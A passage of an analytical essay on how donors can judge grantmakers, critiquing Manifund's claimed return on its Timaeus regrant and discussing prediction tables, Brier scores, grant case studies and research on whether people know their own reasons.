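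Dividing one year's fundraising by another's makes sense only if Timaeus "sold" the same fraction of itself each time. A company that sells a tenth of its shares for $600,000, and later a tenth for $32 million, has become 53 times as valuable. If the later buyers got a fifth for their $32 million, the company is only about 27 times as valuable. Manifund openly makes this assumption and a second one, that all the donations in a year count as a single round. The second assumption works against Manifund, since it gives SFF the same return as the regrantors who took the risk months earlier.

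The result is sensitive to these choices, as the following variations show.

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 stake |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own figures | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for the Resolution grant | $19.1 million |
| Only the guaranteed part of the grant counts | $5.15 million |
| Resolution "sold" twice as large a fraction as Timaeus did in 2023 | $3.8 million |
| Each of the three later yearly rounds diluted earlier backers by 20% | $3.9 million |

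The third row reflects the terms in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The last row accounts for dilution, which Manifund leaves out. Early investors own a smaller share of a company each time it issues new shares.

The 20% is also a guess. Manifund calls it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the other half from the British government's AI Security Institute. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the $160 million as support for an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was the institute's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving might have made a similar grant to Irving without Timaeus, in which case the right share could be far below 20%.

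### What the $160 million measures

Still, $4 million would be a remarkable return on $143,000. The more serious problem is that Manifund measures success by another funder's grant, which pays for research that hasn't happened yet. Resolution opened in June 2026, and the $160 million reflects what Coefficient Giving expects from it. Startup valuations are forecasts too, but a startup eventually has to earn money from customers, and investors who overpaid find out. If Coefficient Giving is wrong about Resolution, no comparable event will correct the figure of 53.

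Coefficient Giving's opinion is still evidence, since it employs full-time staff to investigate grants and had funded Timaeus before. But its opinion isn't fully independent of Manifund's. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says that the regrantors' public explanations of their donations were helpful evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders such as SFF, and Manifund (2025) thought that early comments from two regrantors had probably helped Timaeus raise more from these funders. This help is valuable if the project is good, but it also means that the later grants partly repeat the regrantors' judgement. A donor who treats those grants as separate confirmation therefore counts some of the evidence twice.

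The size of the grant is even less informative about the regrantors. More than half of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Some of the 53-fold growth therefore comes from the funder making larger grants, which nobody choosing projects in August 2023 could take credit for. This resembles Holmström's burglary, since the regrantors' skill may have affected whether Timaeus succeeded without affecting how much Coefficient Giving had to spend three years later. A fairer test would compare Timaeus with other projects that started in 2023 and faced the same change in funding.

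Other results are more modest than the $160 million but closer to the grant's purpose, because they concern the research. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written soon after he joined Manifund, Richardson (2025) says the grant aimed to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. He thought it had turned out to be, and pointed to several papers and the field's first conference. He called his views low-confidence and said he was not well placed to judge the research agenda's prospects himself.

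### How much would have happened anyway

An investor who buys shares early keeps the profit even if somebody else would have bought them the next day. But a donor who wants to know what her money achieved has to subtract whatever would have happened without it, which the startup analogy leaves out.

Manifund's own staff had considered the question a year earlier. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably, though not certainly, have raised its other money without the regrants. He credited them with helping Timaeus start several months sooner and with more financial security. Jesse Hoogland, its founder, also said the money let the team start months earlier, and he was "pretty sure" the early support had played a significant role in later fundraising.

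As a rough calculation, if we accept the $7.6 million value for the stake and ignore the value of an earlier start, the regrant covers the programme's $5.2 million cost only if there was at least a 68% chance that Timaeus would never have started without it (5.2 ÷ 7.6). Richardson seems to have put that chance below 50%. If it was 20%, the stake's expected value is about $1.5 million, which is ten times what the regrantors spent but much less than the programme's cost.

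Manifund could reply that the earlier start was the main benefit. Its post cites a forecast, *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. In that scenario, helping a safety project start three months sooner would be very valuable. This may be right, but it is a different argument, and it requires an estimate of what three months of Timaeus's work in 2023 was worth, which the 53-fold return doesn't provide.

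The choice of measure would also affect which projects regrantors look for. A regrantor who expected donors to judge her by later grants from Coefficient Giving would do best to guess what Coefficient Giving was about to fund and fund it first. One reader who commented on Manifund's post proposed repaying small funders when a larger one later funds the same project, and welcomed this incentive because small funders may be faster and do more good per dollar. But one of Richardson's criteria for a good regrant is that it funds an opportunity Coefficient Giving might miss. Those projects would score badly on this measure even if they did a lot of good.

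### Whether the hits are the result

Manifund also chose its example after seeing how things turned out. For its fundraising appeal, Manifund (2026) asked Claude to rank its past regrants, then listed the first five and the eighth as its "top hits". Even a mediocre grantmaker will nearly always have a hit to list if it makes enough grants. With the hit rates used earlier, a good grantmaker has an 88% chance of at least one hit in twenty grants, and a mediocre one has a 64% chance. If a donor learns only that a grantmaker had at least one hit in twenty grants, her confidence that it is a good one should rise from 50% to 58%. A hit on one grant chosen in advance would justify 67%. If the grantmaker had made a hundred grants, learning that it had a hit should hardly raise her confidence at all.

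Manifund would probably reply that in hits-based giving, the few hits are the result. It already argues in its appeal that a handful of hits is enough to show the programme's worth. Venture capital investors likewise care about a fund's total return, so one enormous success can make up for forty bankruptcies.

This is a good reply as a claim about the past. Manifund compares its winner with the cost of the whole programme, failures included, so picking the winner afterwards does not bias the comparison. If the $7.6 million were a sound measure of what the regrant achieved, the programme would have paid for itself even if every other regrant had been worthless, as long as none did serious harm. The objections about Coefficient Giving's grant and about what would have happened anyway still apply, because they concern the $7.6 million figure itself.

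However, Manifund is asking for money for new regrants, and the reply is much weaker as a claim about the future. Someone who spent $5.2 million on lottery tickets and won $7.6 million made a profit, but that isn't a good reason to fund more tickets. To tell whether Manifund's regrantors are skilled, a donor needs to count failures as well as successes, using a definition of success that doesn't depend on which projects did well. Manifund makes this count possible by publishing every regrant. Even then, Timaeus's success is little evidence of any one regrantor's skill, because four regrantors share the credit and one of them, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland and knew him far better than an outside donor could.

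Hubinger's knowledge is also the best reason to take the result seriously. Richardson presents access to regrantors' private information as a main advantage of the programme, so a reviewer who saw only the written case for Timaeus would miss much of what Hubinger knew. His record over many regrants could show whether that kind of knowledge leads to better choices. Manifund already intends to use track records this way. In the more ambitious version of its plan, 15 "proven" regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000. If one hit raises the next project's chance of success only from 7.5% to 8.3%, it could not justify a fourfold difference, so Manifund would need longer records, or something other than results, to support the larger budgets.

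## The case for checking the stated reasons one by one

A grant rationale is a set of claims, many of which can be checked long before anyone knows whether the grant worked. In the $150,000 example, one such claim is that the researcher had enough computing power. A donor who can't wait for a long record of successful grants could check such claims one at a time and judge the grantmaker by whether the important ones were true.

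Checking the stated reasons one by one is a compromise between grading only the reasoning and letting results count. It uses facts that emerge after the decision, which a decision analyst would not, but only facts that bear on something the grantmaker relied on. It yields several pieces of evidence per grant, instead of the one that comes from counting results, and it shows the funder what to fix, such as the missing phone call to the ministry in the earlier example. The method assumes that the written reasons are the ones that led to the decision, which some critics doubt.

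### How to run the check

The grantmaker writes down the reasons and dates them before anyone knows the result, and preferably before the funder pays. Someone then sorts them into factual claims, predictions and value judgements. "She has made the method work on two small models" is a factual claim that a colleague could confirm the same week. "There is a 15% chance that it will work on a large model" is a prediction, so it needs a deadline and a definition of "work" that both the grantmaker and a sceptic would accept. "An 85% chance of failure is acceptable" is a value judgement. No later event can refute it, so a reviewer can only ask whether the funder agrees with it and applies it to other grants.

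The grantmaker also records doubts and what would change their mind. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report, which explains 21 grants worth $875,150, has good examples. Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers, recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student, even though he thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one as large, without endorsements of the work from other researchers he trusted. A reviewer therefore knows which reason was decisive and whom to ask about it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had asked for $150,000, and Habryka recommended $70,000 because nobody was working on it full time. He could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if it found a competent person to lead it, which a reviewer could check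 a year later.

Someone other than the grantmaker should check the reasons, starting with the facts, then the predictions, and read the final report last. Even careful reviewers make mistakes, so a second person should check their work. GiveWell, which recommends charities after detailed research, compares some of its grants with its original expectations two or three years later. It published *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* on 9 July 2025. Twelve days later, its staff found an error in their estimates for New Incentives, a charity that pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have children vaccinated, and they then rechecked that review and another one.

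Finally, the reviewer gives each reason one of four grades. A reason *held* if it was true and *failed* if it was false. It is *untestable* if the reviewer can't get evidence that would settle it, and *irrelevant* if the grantmaker would have made the same decision without it. A reason nobody has checked gets no grade. Alex Zhu, another manager of the fund in 2019, justified three grants of $30,000 partly by saying that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. Only Zhu could know whether that was true. But he also said that researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, would assess the quality of the work, so a reviewer could ask them.

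When a stated reason turns out to be false, the reviewer needs to find out when it became false and whether the grantmaker could have known. For example, if a grant relied on a ministry's promise that was never made, the grantmaker was careless. But if the ministry made the promise and broke it after an election, the grantmaker was unlucky and should not lose marks.

The stated reasons for a grant can also be wrong because they are too pessimistic. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), Alex Cohen reports that the early grants to New Incentives were about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had predicted. That is good news for the children, but the forecast was still bad, and the same mistake may be causing GiveWell to reject other good programmes.

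The reviewer should decide which reasons mattered and whether the grant followed from them, not just count how many were true. A grantmaker could fill a file with true but trivial facts, or write five true reasons that do not justify the conclusion.

### Decision journals

The simplest tool for this is a *decision journal*, a dated private record of a decision, its reasons, the alternatives and the expected results. In Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin*, the investment strategist recalls asking the psychologist Daniel Kahneman what single thing would most improve an investor's performance. Kahneman told him to buy a cheap notebook and, whenever he made a consequential decision, write down what he expected to happen and why. People tend to remember their past thinking as better than it was, and with the notebook they can check what they actually thought.

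Mauboussin adds that an investor's stock may go up for reasons very different from the ones the investor expected. Without the notebook, the investor would probably take the profit as proof of good judgement and use the same bad argument again.

Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* offers a template with eight entries: the situation, the problem, the variables that govern it, the complications, the alternatives and why they were rejected, the range of possible outcomes, the expected outcome with probabilities, and the time of day and how the writer feels. The last entry is useful because people may decide differently when they are tired. For a funder, the rejected alternatives may be the most valuable entry. If the $40,000 pilot isn't in the file, a reviewer can't tell whether the grantmaker weighed it or never thought of it.

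Neither Farnam Street article cites a study in which people who kept a journal went on to make better decisions, so the case for journals is mostly an anecdote and a plausible mechanism. Because a journal is private, a grantmaker can admit in it that an applicant was charming and that this may have affected the decision, which few people would write in a file the applicant might read. But privacy also means that nobody except the writer checks the entry.

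### Reasoning transparency

Other people read a grant rationale, so it has to show them how much to trust each claim. Luke Muehlhauser wrote a guide to this in 2017 for his then employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He called the goal *reasoning transparency*, which a document has if a reader can easily answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?"

Muehlhauser mainly recommends that writers open with a summary that links to the details, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. He admits that his own report on carbohydrates and obesity did not make clear that randomised trials played the largest part in his conclusion. A reviewer of that report could have spent days checking evidence that hardly affected the conclusion.

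Muehlhauser's list of kinds of support is especially useful for grants. It starts with careful examination of studies that the writer feels qualified to assess, and further down it includes quick skimming, expert opinion that the writer can't easily judge, and "a vague impression". Muehlhauser accepts vague impressions as long as the writer admits to them. He approves of the phrase "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which would rarely appear in a scientific paper.

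Suppose a grantmaker writes that no other funder is considering the researcher, and this turns out to be false. If the grantmaker added "I rang three funders on Tuesday", one of them probably misled the grantmaker or changed its mind. If the grantmaker added "as far as I know" instead, they were honest about not having checked. The reviewer can then ask whether it was worth checking. In the earlier example, phoning the other funders was worth up to $30,000.

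Muehlhauser also shows how to turn a vague phrase into a testable claim. In a report on insomnia, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list "fairly complete". In a footnote, he explained that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a certain kind. Another researcher could check this by searching for reviews he missed and counting them.

All this takes time. One GiveWell review of a malaria charity has 125 endnotes. Muehlhauser thinks most organisations should not go that far, and an evaluator with nine minutes per application couldn't. But writing "I haven't checked" or marking the deciding reason takes only a few seconds.

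### Open Philanthropy's prediction table

Open Philanthropy built part of this procedure into its grant files. Its *Internal Forecasts* dates the practice to early 2016, when staff began writing down explicit probabilities for events that mattered to their decisions. They wanted to state the predictions they were already relying on. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that the organisation was encouraging predictions but not putting much effort into making sure they could be measured later.

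By 2022, grant investigators recommending a grant could record predictions in an optional table in the internal write-up, as *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes. The table has columns for the probability, the predicted event and the deadline, which is ideally a date rather than "in one year". Two more columns, for the score (True, False or Not Assessed) and comments, stay blank until later. The instructions suggest looking through the write-up for "expectations or worries" that could become predictions. Each write-up has about three to eight of them.

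After the funder approves the grant, staff copy the predictions into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator usually scores the predictions then, while finding out how the work went. Otherwise, the investigator scores them after the deadline.

Prieto (2022) gave the talk *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* at a workshop run by the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and filled in the table with predictions about the institute. One gave a 40% chance that the institute would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk by 1 July 2022. He had scored it "True", noting that he was there.

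Real predictions are harder to write well. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by 1 January 2018. Anyone with a staff list could check that. Another investigator gave a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts and support staff within three months, and two or three senior associates and a communications person within six to nine months. If the grantee hired everyone except the communications person, one scorer might mark the prediction "False" and another "True". The investigator should have split this into separate predictions.

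Some predictions can be checked by asking for someone's opinion. For example, one investigator put a 75% chance on a trusted expert thinking the grantee's work "very good" after two years. This kind of prediction suits AI safety research, which the investigator may not be qualified to judge, as long as the file names the expert in advance. A prediction that the funder will want to renew the grant is less useful, because the investigator who makes it may also recommend the renewal.

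GiveWell had trouble with deadlines, and *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) gives the example of a water programme it funded in January 2022. GiveWell's researchers thought there was a 60% chance that, by April 2023, they would estimate the programme to be at least "6x to 8x" as cost-effective as cash transfers. They lacked new data, so they had not updated the estimate by then. The threshold is also unclear, since an estimate of 7x would meet the lower figure but not the higher one.

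The main weakness of Open Philanthropy's table is that investigators choose and score their own predictions. Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the principle that people start to game a measure once it becomes a target. An investigator might pick easy questions or resolve unclear cases generously, perhaps without noticing. He considered bringing in outsiders but noted that the files are confidential, the predictions require a lot of background knowledge, and an outsider who pressed grantees for answers could damage the funder's relations with them. A colleague from another team might avoid some of these problems.

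The table also covers only predictions, so it can't be used to check whether the researcher had made her method work on two small models. But it has a large advantage over counting successes. In an internal document that Open Philanthropy quotes, Muehlhauser points out that a funder may never know whether its grant caused a success, but it can always check whether the things it predicted happened about as often as it said they would.

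### The Brier score

A reviewer can't mark a single probability right or wrong but can grade a set of predictions together, most commonly with the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

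Suppose that the file on the $150,000 grant contains these five predictions.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| She starts running tests on a large model by 1 March | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| She hires an engineer by 1 June | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| She publishes her results, good or bad, by 31 December | 80% | No | 0.6400 |
| The method works on the large model by 31 December | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
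| A second funder offers her money by 31 December | 15% | No | 0.0225 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.765, so the Brier score is 0.153. Most of it comes from the missing publication, and very little comes from the failure of the method, which someone judging by results would notice first.

To see what the grantmaker is good and bad at, a reviewer can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

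The *calibration error* measures how far the stated probabilities were from how often the events happened. Two of the three events given an 80% chance happened, or 67%, and neither of the two given a 15% chance did. The gaps are 13 and 15 percentage points. Squaring each gap and averaging over the five predictions gives 0.020.

*Resolution* measures how well the grantmaker separated events that happened from events that didn't, and a higher figure is better. Two of the five events happened, a base rate of 40%. Events in the 80% group happened 27 percentage points more often than that, and events in the 15% group 40 points less often. Squaring these differences and averaging them over the five events gives 0.107.

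*Base-rate uncertainty* is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.240. It depends on the events, not on the grantmaker's skill at telling them apart. The three parts give 0.020 − 0.107 + 0.240, which is 0.153 again.

A grantmaker who said 40% for all five events would have had no calibration error but also no resolution, and would have scored 0.240. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, note that statistical adjustments can correct poor calibration afterwards but can't improve resolution. If a grantmaker's 80% predictions come true 65% of the time, the funder can read "80%" as 65%, but if a grantmaker says 40% about everything, no adjustment will help the funder choose between projects. Muehlhauser finds it plausible that training mostly improves calibration, while knowledge of the subject improves resolution.

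The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a grantmaker believes that an event has probability p but writes q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest (best) when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 15% but writes 30% to make a grant look better raises their expected score on that prediction from 0.1275 to 0.15. That is a small penalty if the higher figure would get the grant approved. The formula also doesn't stop people from choosing easy questions, such as whether the grantee will still exist next month.

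Five predictions are far too few to judge anyone. If the researcher had published on time, the score would have been 0.033 instead of 0.153. The split is even less reliable. Three predictions made at 80% can only come true 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated grantmaker would appear to have some calibration error. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that the traditional split gives biased estimates. The split also requires grouped forecasts, so a reviewer often has to round them first.

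Comparisons between grantmakers can mislead too. Someone who funds long shots and correctly gives each a 10% chance will score about 0.09, while someone who funds even bets and correctly says 50% will score 0.25. Neither has any resolution, and the difference comes entirely from the kinds of grants they make. The score also gives a forecast about hiring an engineer the same weight as one about whether the method will succeed, so a reviewer still has to read the file. Prieto warned that good foresight is not the same as good decisions, because an event's probability has nothing to do with its importance.

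### Robert Miles's videos

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report is a good place to try the full procedure. Habryka wrote that he tried to give his "real reasons" and his biggest hesitations, even where he thought other arguments would be easier to defend in public. Few funders publish this much. According to *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy no longer publishes in-depth write-ups of its grants by default.

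In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up what had become of the fund's grants. He relied mainly on brief internet searches, and he published his notes on only two grants to avoid embarrassing the other recipients. He judged how the projects turned out, so the grades below for each reason are not his. Those grades also can't be blind to the outcomes, since the results are public.

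One of the two grants was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Habryka was "pretty confident" that it was a good idea, but he gave no probabilities or deadlines.

| Habryka's reason | How to check it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views | Look at the channel | Held |
| Nobody else Habryka knew in the field had invested as much in learning to make good videos | Ask around | No grade |
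| Miles's explanations were accurate and avoided needless partisanship | Have a specialist watch some | No grade |
| He aimed to interest future researchers and not just to get a large audience | Find out whether viewers became researchers | No grade |
| Video is a valuable medium for explaining ideas | Too general to check | Untestable |
| He came up with the term "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to accept correction | Ask researchers who were there | Irrelevant |

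Sempere repeats the figure of 20,000 views without disputing it. He reports that the nine videos Miles made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000 views, and he rates the grant "more successful than expected".

This is a good result, but what Habryka hoped was that the videos would interest future researchers. He had made no prediction about the size of the audience, and he had praised Miles for not sacrificing the quality of his explanations to get more views. Sempere agrees that the important question is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he says is uncertain and hard to measure.

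Sempere puts the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming a grant of the same size each year, but his figures ($78,000 for 963,000 views) give closer to 8 cents. He suggests the true cost could be higher, since Miles also had income from supporters, and thinks even 30 cents would be cheap. Whether it is cheap depends on what the views lead to. At 8 cents a view, each new researcher costs about $80,000 if one view in a million leads somebody to become a researcher, and about $8,000 if one in 100,000 does.

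Habryka could have made this reason testable by writing, for instance, that there was a 30% chance that at least three people starting in AI safety research by April 2021 would name Miles's videos as a main influence. A training programme could ask applicants about their main influences in its application form.

Suppose the answer had been that nobody did, but that a viewer gave a large sum to a research group. The grant would have succeeded, but not for the stated reason. A funder that looked only at results would count this as a success for Habryka, while one that checked his reasons would see that he had picked the right person but had been wrong about how the videos would help. The second funder would be more cautious if he used the same argument to fund another video-maker.

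### The Kocherga hub in Moscow

The other grant, of $50,000, went to the team behind Kocherga, a Moscow café that charged for time instead of drinks. It hosted events for effective altruists and rationalists, a community of people who try to improve their reasoning. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, wanted to hire two people, improve the workshops and create a model for similar groups elsewhere.

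| Habryka's reason | Evidence by 2021 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 100 people a week came to its events | 100 to 120 registrations a week, online | Held |
| It was financially self-sustaining | The grant kept it alive until 2020 | Failed |
| It valued careful thinking, though closer ties with effective altruism might weaken this | None | No grade |
| The grant could help talented people and ideas reach English-speaking researchers | None | No grade |
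| A Russian community could take opportunities closed to others, for example in AI policy | None, and Habryka himself found this hard to evaluate | Untestable |

The evidence comes from Matyuhin's answers, which Sempere quotes. The attendance claim barely merits its grade, because people who register for an online event do not always attend and a 2021 figure is indirect evidence about 2019.

Habryka called the café "financially self-sustaining" and credited its team with being largely self-sufficient for four years. But he had also quoted from the application, in which the team said it needed to cover its current expenses until it became profitable. Perhaps the café could pay its rent but not the people who worked on the wider project. Even so, a reviewer could have noticed the tension without waiting for the grant's results.

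Matyuhin later said that the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, after which it became financially independent. If the café had covered its own costs in 2019, the $50,000 would only have helped it expand. Because it hadn't, the money may have saved it. The grant may therefore have done more good because one of Habryka's reasons was wrong. He still deserves a lower mark on that reason, since he had used the team's apparent self-sufficiency as evidence of its skill.

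The physical meeting place at the centre of the application did not last through the period either. The team moved everything to Zoom and ran eight to twelve events a week. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected" and thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as before. But in 2019 that case had depended largely on talented people and good ideas from Russia reaching the groups working on AI and other long-term risks. Habryka had worried that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the community, though he thought the language barrier might explain this. Nobody seems to have counted how many people reached those groups, although Matyuhin could probably have named them.

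Habryka wrote that he would want to talk more to the organisers before making more grants of this kind. If he had asked them about the café's accounts before making this grant, he might have learned that the money would go towards keeping the café open.

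## The case against relying on written reasons

Checking a grantmaker's stated reasons shows how well they judge only if those reasons helped produce the decision. Some critics doubt that people know why they choose as they do. If they are right, a funder could keep accurate files and still learn little about its own judgement. Others think grantmakers could record their real reasons, but that having to defend them later would push them towards safe projects that are easy to explain, which could make the funder's grants worse.

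### Decisions that are hard to write down

Karnofsky raised the second worry in his 2016 essay on hits-based giving for Open Philanthropy. He feared that staff would anticipate the public write-up and avoid grants whose case depended on scattered information that is hard to summarise. His example was the organisation's work on macroeconomic stabilisation, the policies that governments and central banks use to limit recessions. Its staff had formed their views over years of discussion with specialists. Karnofsky thought the subject was neglected partly because it was hard to explain, and that this made it more attractive to a funder looking for hits. A funder that backed only what outsiders could easily follow would end up funding causes that already had broad appeal.

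Karnofsky's ideal grant starts with a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply and is excited about a person whose approach few others appreciate. The idea may sound strange to him at first, but when he asks how it might fail, he finds that the staff member has already thought hard about his questions. He required staff to explain only the arguments that seemed most noteworthy or questionable, and he expected to ask less as trust grew. This is still a test of reasoning, but it happens in conversation, where he can follow up on a weak answer, which an auditor reading the file two years later can't do.

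The organisation also tried to separate deciding from explaining. Once the decision-makers had approved the basic ideas behind a grant, other staff rewrote the internal write-up for the public. A process audit should therefore use the internal version. A reviewer would also want to know about staff's personal relationships with the organisations being funded, but according to a footnote in the essay, the organisation has not written about these publicly since August 2017.

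Coefficient Giving has since rewritten the essay and dropped the warning about written justification. In the new version, Coefficient Giving asks for grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs". But it still doesn't require consensus, because compromise tends to filter out unusual ideas. It also lets experienced staff approve some grants at short notice, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

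Karnofsky gives good reasons to expect that some excellent grants will have little written justification, but that doesn't make a lack of justification a good sign. A grantmaker who can't quite put the case into words may be drawing on deep knowledge or on prejudice, and may not be able to tell which.

### What people know about their own reasons

In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A study in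 which 378 people compared nightgowns also found a position effect.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. "Ocean" and "moon", for example, were meant to prompt "Tide". On average the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

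In one study, students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, accent and mannerisms attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. The students who disliked him claimed that his accent and mannerisms had caused the dislike. A grantmaker who likes an applicant on the phone might similarly conclude that her plan is clear and her budget sensible, and record both in the file as reasons.

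Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by asking what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from a novel, with certain passages removed for some of them. The passages had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact. Students who had read the passages thought they had increased the impact, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. On this account, people are right about their reasons when the real influence is noticeable and plausible. A grantmaker could therefore correctly report funding an applicant because nobody else would, but would be likely to miss the influence of reading her application last before lunch, if it had one.

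Studies like these compare groups, so they can't show that any particular person gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* by using a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was still no more than 26% when the researchers included people who said at the end that they had suspected something.

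Most participants who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been why they chose. Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. A few participants gave their original reason, for example by praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph they now held. The same laboratory later switched samples of jam and tea after people had chosen between them, and they noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

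These findings are disputed. Critics of the 1977 paper argued that several of its studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one showed people did have access to their mental processes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the paper's legacy "mixed" because it is widely cited but no research programme had continued its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study have misidentified what introspection is meant to report. A shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt finest to her without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

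Grantmakers also have advantages over the people in these experiments. The shoppers were choosing among identical goods, so they had no good reason to prefer one. Participants in the face study had little at stake, and many had only two or five seconds to look. Those who could take as long as they liked noticed more of the swaps. A grantmaker may spend weeks on an application and discuss it with colleagues, and the main considerations are hard to miss. The findings probably apply best to applications close to the funder's bar, where the reasons for and against are nearly equal and something trivial can change the decision.

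Writing the rationale before the decision helps with part of this problem. Psychologists who asked people to describe their thinking after a task found substantial forgetting or fabrication in every task they tried. A dated note prevents the forgetting, but it can't record an influence that the writer never noticed.

### Testing a reason that may not be the real one

A reason can be true whether or not it caused the decision. Tide may well have been the best-known detergent, even though the word pairs prompted some of the students to name it. If a grantmaker writes that a researcher has access to enough computing power, a reviewer can call the researcher's university to check, even if the grantmaker really chose her because she was charming. Forecasts can also be judged regardless of how they were made. A 15% chance from a hunch gets the same Brier score as one from a spreadsheet, and if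 a grantmaker's hunches score well over many predictions, the funder should trust them.

Given this reply, the checks can still show whether a particular grant had a sound case. They are less useful to a donor who wants to know whether the grantmaker will choose well next year. A grantmaker might fund an applicant because of their charm and then look for true statements to support the decision. Those statements could all pass the checks, and the grantmaker could still fund a bad plan from the next charming applicant.

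A reviewer can test whether a stated reason affected the decisions by checking how often it also applied to the applications that the grantmaker turned down. Suppose the grantmaker accurately cites "strong track record" in 18 of 20 successful files. If 17 of the 20 rejected applicants also had strong track records, this can't be what separated the two groups. If only four did, it probably had something to do with the choice. The funder could also borrow the psychologists' method and vary one thing at a time, such as by giving two colleagues the same applications in a different order or removing the applicants' names from one set. If the ratings change, order or names matter, whatever reasons the colleagues write down.

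Comparing grants with rejected applications requires records of the rejections, which take time to write. Evaluators in the 2026 Survival and Flourishing Fund round were nominally committed to 30 hours. At 20 minutes each, writing rationales for 200 applications would take 67 hours, while writing them for only the 30 most likely grants would take 10. A random sample of ten rejections would add about three hours and be enough to start the comparison.

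### How having to justify a decision changes it

The file may misdescribe the decision, and having to write it may also change the decision. Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, having to justify how one reached a judgement, from *outcome accountability*, having to answer for whether the judgement proved right. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied both for decades, told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences how people decide, but not always for the better. Sometimes people adopt the views of whoever will be judging them.

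*Do the Right Thing*, which reports an experiment simulating a meeting about advertising copy, warns that managers who have to justify themselves may fall back on the style of deciding that their own colleagues prefer. In an advertising agency, the research department tends to favour numbers and analysis, while the creative department favours empathy and personal judgement, so this can make it harder for a mixed group to agree. Similarly, a grantmaker will probably write more expected-value calculations if its auditors like them, or enlist more famous referees if its auditors respect them, but neither change would necessarily improve the grants.

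Process accountability can also produce the "defensive crouch" that Annie Duke attributes to judging people by their results, because someone who followed the accepted procedure has an excuse when things go wrong. A grantmaker might have $150,000 and two applicants. A university laboratory has a 50% chance of producing something worth $400,000, and its file would contain publications, references and a detailed budget. A self-taught researcher has a 10% chance of producing something worth $5 million, and the case for her rests on two long conversations. The second grant has the higher expected value, at $500,000 against $200,000, but the first is much easier to defend. An auditor who rewards thorough documentation would be encouraging the grantmaker to choose the laboratory.

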